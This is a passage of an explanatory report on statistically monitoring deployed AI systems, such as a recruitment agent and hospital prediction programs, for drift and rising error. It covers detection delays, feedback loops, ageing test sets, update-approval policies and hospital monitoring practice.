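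Both calculations assume that the cases are independent and that the error rate jumps from one known value to another. Recruitment errors probably come in clusters, since one badly worded job description can spoil the ranking of 50 applicants, so false alarms would be more frequent than the formula gives. A gradual rise takes longer to detect than a jump. The same test would detect a larger jump, to 10%, sooner, after about 80 cases.

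### When few outcomes are known

The 410 cases must have known answers, but most applications don't. Suppose a customer receives 200 applications a week, and a recruiter reads ten of them, chosen at random, without seeing the agent's ranking. The test would then take about 41 weeks to detect that the error rate had doubled. By then, the agent would have handled 8,200 applications and made about 164 more errors than usual. With the cautious threshold, detection would take more than two years. In medicine, answers can arrive months after the case, which adds to the delay.

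Detection is harder when each customer's system has its own memory. If the provider pools the results of 500 customers, it has 5,000 labelled cases a week and can detect a general rise in errors, such as one caused by a new model, within a day. But if the notes in one customer's memory double the error rate for that customer alone, the pooled rate rises only from 2% to 2.004%, too little to notice.

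The provider could instead run 500 separate tests. With a threshold of 4, one of them would raise a false alarm about every two weeks. A higher threshold could reduce this to about one a year across all customers, but detection would then take about 810 cases, or 81 weeks. If every recruiter had a separate memory, each test would receive even fewer cases. Sibanda and Sibanda had the same problem on a smaller scale when they monitored first-time mothers separately from other mothers. They warn that splitting cases into groups makes small changes harder to detect and increases the risk of false alarms.

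A provider can detect a change from fewer cases by monitoring a more common fault. In the French hospitals that Cordier and colleagues studied, 19% of operations led to a major adverse event. When a rate that high doubles, each case provides about 12 times as much evidence as in the example of 2% and 4%. The recruitment provider could track how often recruiters move an applicant by more than ten places, which happens far more often than a serious error and needs no extra labelling. This measure is imperfect because recruiters who trust the agent too much will correct it less.

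Signals that need no labels can be even faster. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* tries to find where in a text a language model starts making things up. It estimates that 33 automatically measured features provide about 3.5 units of evidence per token, about 440 times as much as one labelled case in the recruitment example. A large change in such signals is easy to detect, but someone still has to find out whether it is harmful.

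### The Agent Stability Index

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes combining many signals into one number, the Agent Stability Index, for systems in which several agents work together. It has 12 measures in four groups:

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; stability of reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy |
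| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools the agents choose, in what order, and with what settings |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents; messages needed to hand over a task; whether agents keep to their roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of answers; new kinds of error; how often people intervene |

The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The index then measures stability over a moving window of 50 interactions, with 1 meaning perfect stability. A value below 0.75 for three windows in a row counts as drift.

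In Rath's results, the index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions, and systems that had drifted completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. All 847 workflows were simulated, although the paper's limitations section refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services", which could suggest that real companies supplied the data. The figures follow from the simulation's model of drift, so they are not evidence of how often real agents drift or how much harm drift does.

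The design also has weaknesses that better data would not fix. Rath calls the rate of human intervention the ultimate indicator of drift, but it carries only a third of its group's weight, or about 0.07 of the index. If every other measure were perfect and people had to correct the agents every time, the index would still be 0.93. The baseline of 20 interactions is also small. If the true success rate is 87%, the rate measured in 20 tasks has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points, so part of any drift measured later may be error in the baseline.

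A more serious problem for agents with memory is that the index penalises most change. A recruitment agent that learned exactly what its recruiters taught it would score lower because its answers would differ from those it gave on its first day. The individual measures are still useful for spotting changes to investigate. If the agent suddenly starts to use its tools in a different order, an engineer can replay a few cases to find out why.

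### Outcomes that the system has changed

Even a provider with plenty of outcome data can misread it, because people act on the system's advice. Suppose a hospital program flags 100 patients as likely to be readmitted within a month, and 40 of them would return without extra care. Their doctors respond by booking follow-up appointments, which prevent half of these readmissions. Only 20 patients return, so the program seems half as accurate as it was.

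Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, including some from the FDA, studied such a program in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023). They simulated 12 situations in which patients' risk changed after the 500th patient, and compared a CUSUM test that ignores the effect of treatment on outcomes with several that correct for it. The uncorrected test varied widely in how quickly it detected the change. It was the fastest when the risk changed for everybody, because the program's apparent accuracy had already dropped as soon as doctors began to follow it, but it was among the slowest in other situations.

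One way to correct for treatment is to assign some of it at random, which made detection faster in some situations and slower in others. Another is to estimate how likely each patient was to receive treatment and give more weight to results from unlikely choices. This fails if doctors follow the program almost every time, because hardly any flagged patients then go untreated. The test that worked best in the study checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients. It needs no such weighting, but without random assignment it is still valid only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the outcomes.

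The same problem can hide a real decline. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) uses simulations to examine how doctors' excessive trust in a program may delay the discovery that it has got worse. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists CB-PDD, a method for detecting whether a shift in the data was caused by the model itself or by something outside it.

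In recruitment, the agent's advice often prevents the outcome that would show whether the advice was right. An applicant whom it ranks 40th gets no interview, so nobody learns whether she would have been excellent. The provider would see only how the highly ranked applicants performed, and an agent that overlooked half of the good candidates could have a perfect record. This is why the recruiter in the earlier example reads randomly chosen applications without seeing the ranking. A customer could also interview a few low-ranked applicants chosen at random, which would give better evidence but take more of everyone's time.

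### Test sets age

A fixed set of test cases avoids this problem, because experts can settle the right answers before the agent sees them. The provider can rerun the same 500 old applications at any time. Over time, though, the set becomes less representative of the agent's current work. Applicants start to write their letters with chatbots, employers drop degree requirements, and an answer that was right two years ago becomes wrong. Developers also learn which test cases the agent fails and fix those first, so the score can rise without a matching improvement in real use.

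Test sets can also become too easy. El Filali and Bedar observe that new benchmarks now lose their value within months, while older ones drove progress for years. If the agent gets 499 of 500 cases right in both March and September, the provider can't tell whether the agent's judgement of difficult cases has changed.

An old set is still useful for checking whether an update has broken anything. El Filali and Bedar point out that a change in the score matters more here than the score itself, and that a sudden drop on familiar cases is a warning even if the cases are dated. A sensible provider would keep the old set for comparisons over time and add fresh, blindly labelled cases every month. It should report the two scores separately, because a change in a combined score could be due to the new cases alone.

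### Updates that are each slightly worse

The provider also has to choose which earlier version to compare each update with. Suppose an agent finds 90% of suitable applicants, and the provider accepts any update whose rate is at most two percentage points lower than the previous version's. Ten accepted updates could then lower the rate to 70%. If the provider compared every update with the original version instead, the tenth would still find at least 88%, provided the tests were accurate.

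This is the bio-creep described earlier, which Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon simulated in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*. An update had to be better on either sensitivity or specificity and no more than five points worse on the other. They ran each simulation 50 times under several policies. In the first simulation, a manufacturer kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, swapping the two measures each time.

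When each proposed update was compared only with the latest approved version, about nine updates were approved on average, and sensitivity fell from the original's 78.8% to 71.5%. Specificity fell by nearly as much. When proposed updates were compared with the original version instead, about one was approved, and sensitivity ended at 77.9%.

Comparing updates with a fixed original has a weakness too. It limits how far a program can fall below its starting point but does little to protect later improvements. The problem appeared when the proposed versions first improved and then alternately worsened and improved. Once the program had become much better than the original, it could lose most of that gain and still pass. The policy approved about 42 updates, and sensitivity ended at 74.9%, against 80.1% when updates were compared with the latest version.

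Feng, Emerson and Simon's two stricter policies compare each proposal with the original and with every version approved since. They also limit the errors that build up over many tests. One policy allows an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any 15 consecutive rounds and divides this allowance among the tests, so each test uses a stricter threshold than the usual 5%. The other increases the manufacturer's allowance whenever a version proves clearly better than earlier ones. Both did well in the two simulations, with final sensitivities of about 78% and 80%.

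Stricter tests delay good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the run was about 75% to 76% under the strict policies and 78% when proposals were compared only with the original. All the policies eventually reached about 80%.

The guarantees also depend on a stable population. In one simulation, the proposed versions were worse on average but looked better at certain times. The first strict policy then did worse than making no updates, with an average sensitivity of 68.7% compared with 71.2%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) makes the same criticism of such methods and looks for policies that still work when the data change. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

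For the recruitment agent, each weekly batch of notes could count as an update. The provider would keep the original snapshot and the best one so far, and replay the same cases with both. Comparing the current agent's results with the original's would show whether it still met the certified standard, and comparing them with the best snapshot's would show whether recent notes had undone earlier progress.

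### What hospitals do in practice

Hospitals have more experience monitoring AI than most employers, but many do little of it. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, only 58.1% of hospitals in a national US sample monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous check for drift. The review also describes a program for diagnosing COVID-19 whose score stayed around 0.70 for 19 weeks but varied from 0.66 to 0.74 between periods. The score is the probability that the program rates a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Without the number of patients in each period, a reader can't tell whether this variation was drift or chance.

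Even well-equipped hospitals have been slow to monitor their AI systems. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that their team at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has deployed 17 radiology algorithms since 2019 but has only recently paid more attention to monitoring them, and found few practical reports to learn from. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes monitoring in radiology as often manual and reactive, relying on informal feedback, later audits or reports of harm.

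The simulations by Feng and her co-authors are therefore well ahead of ordinary practice. Sibanda and Sibanda's study of births is closer to it, because it used routine records from an English hospital. Their test raised four alarms in the data for 2005, when 27 babies were born in poor condition, about ten more than expected. But they ran the test on old records, so nobody could respond to the alarms at the time.

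Automation can also remove the checks that hospitals already have. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers programs that would report healthy X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals normally find mistakes by comparing radiologists' readings, which they can't do if no radiologist reads the image. The article suggests that radiologists could still read a random sample of the X-rays the program classifies as normal. Because missed disease is rare among these images, the sample would have to be large, and reading it would take up some of the time the program was supposed to save.
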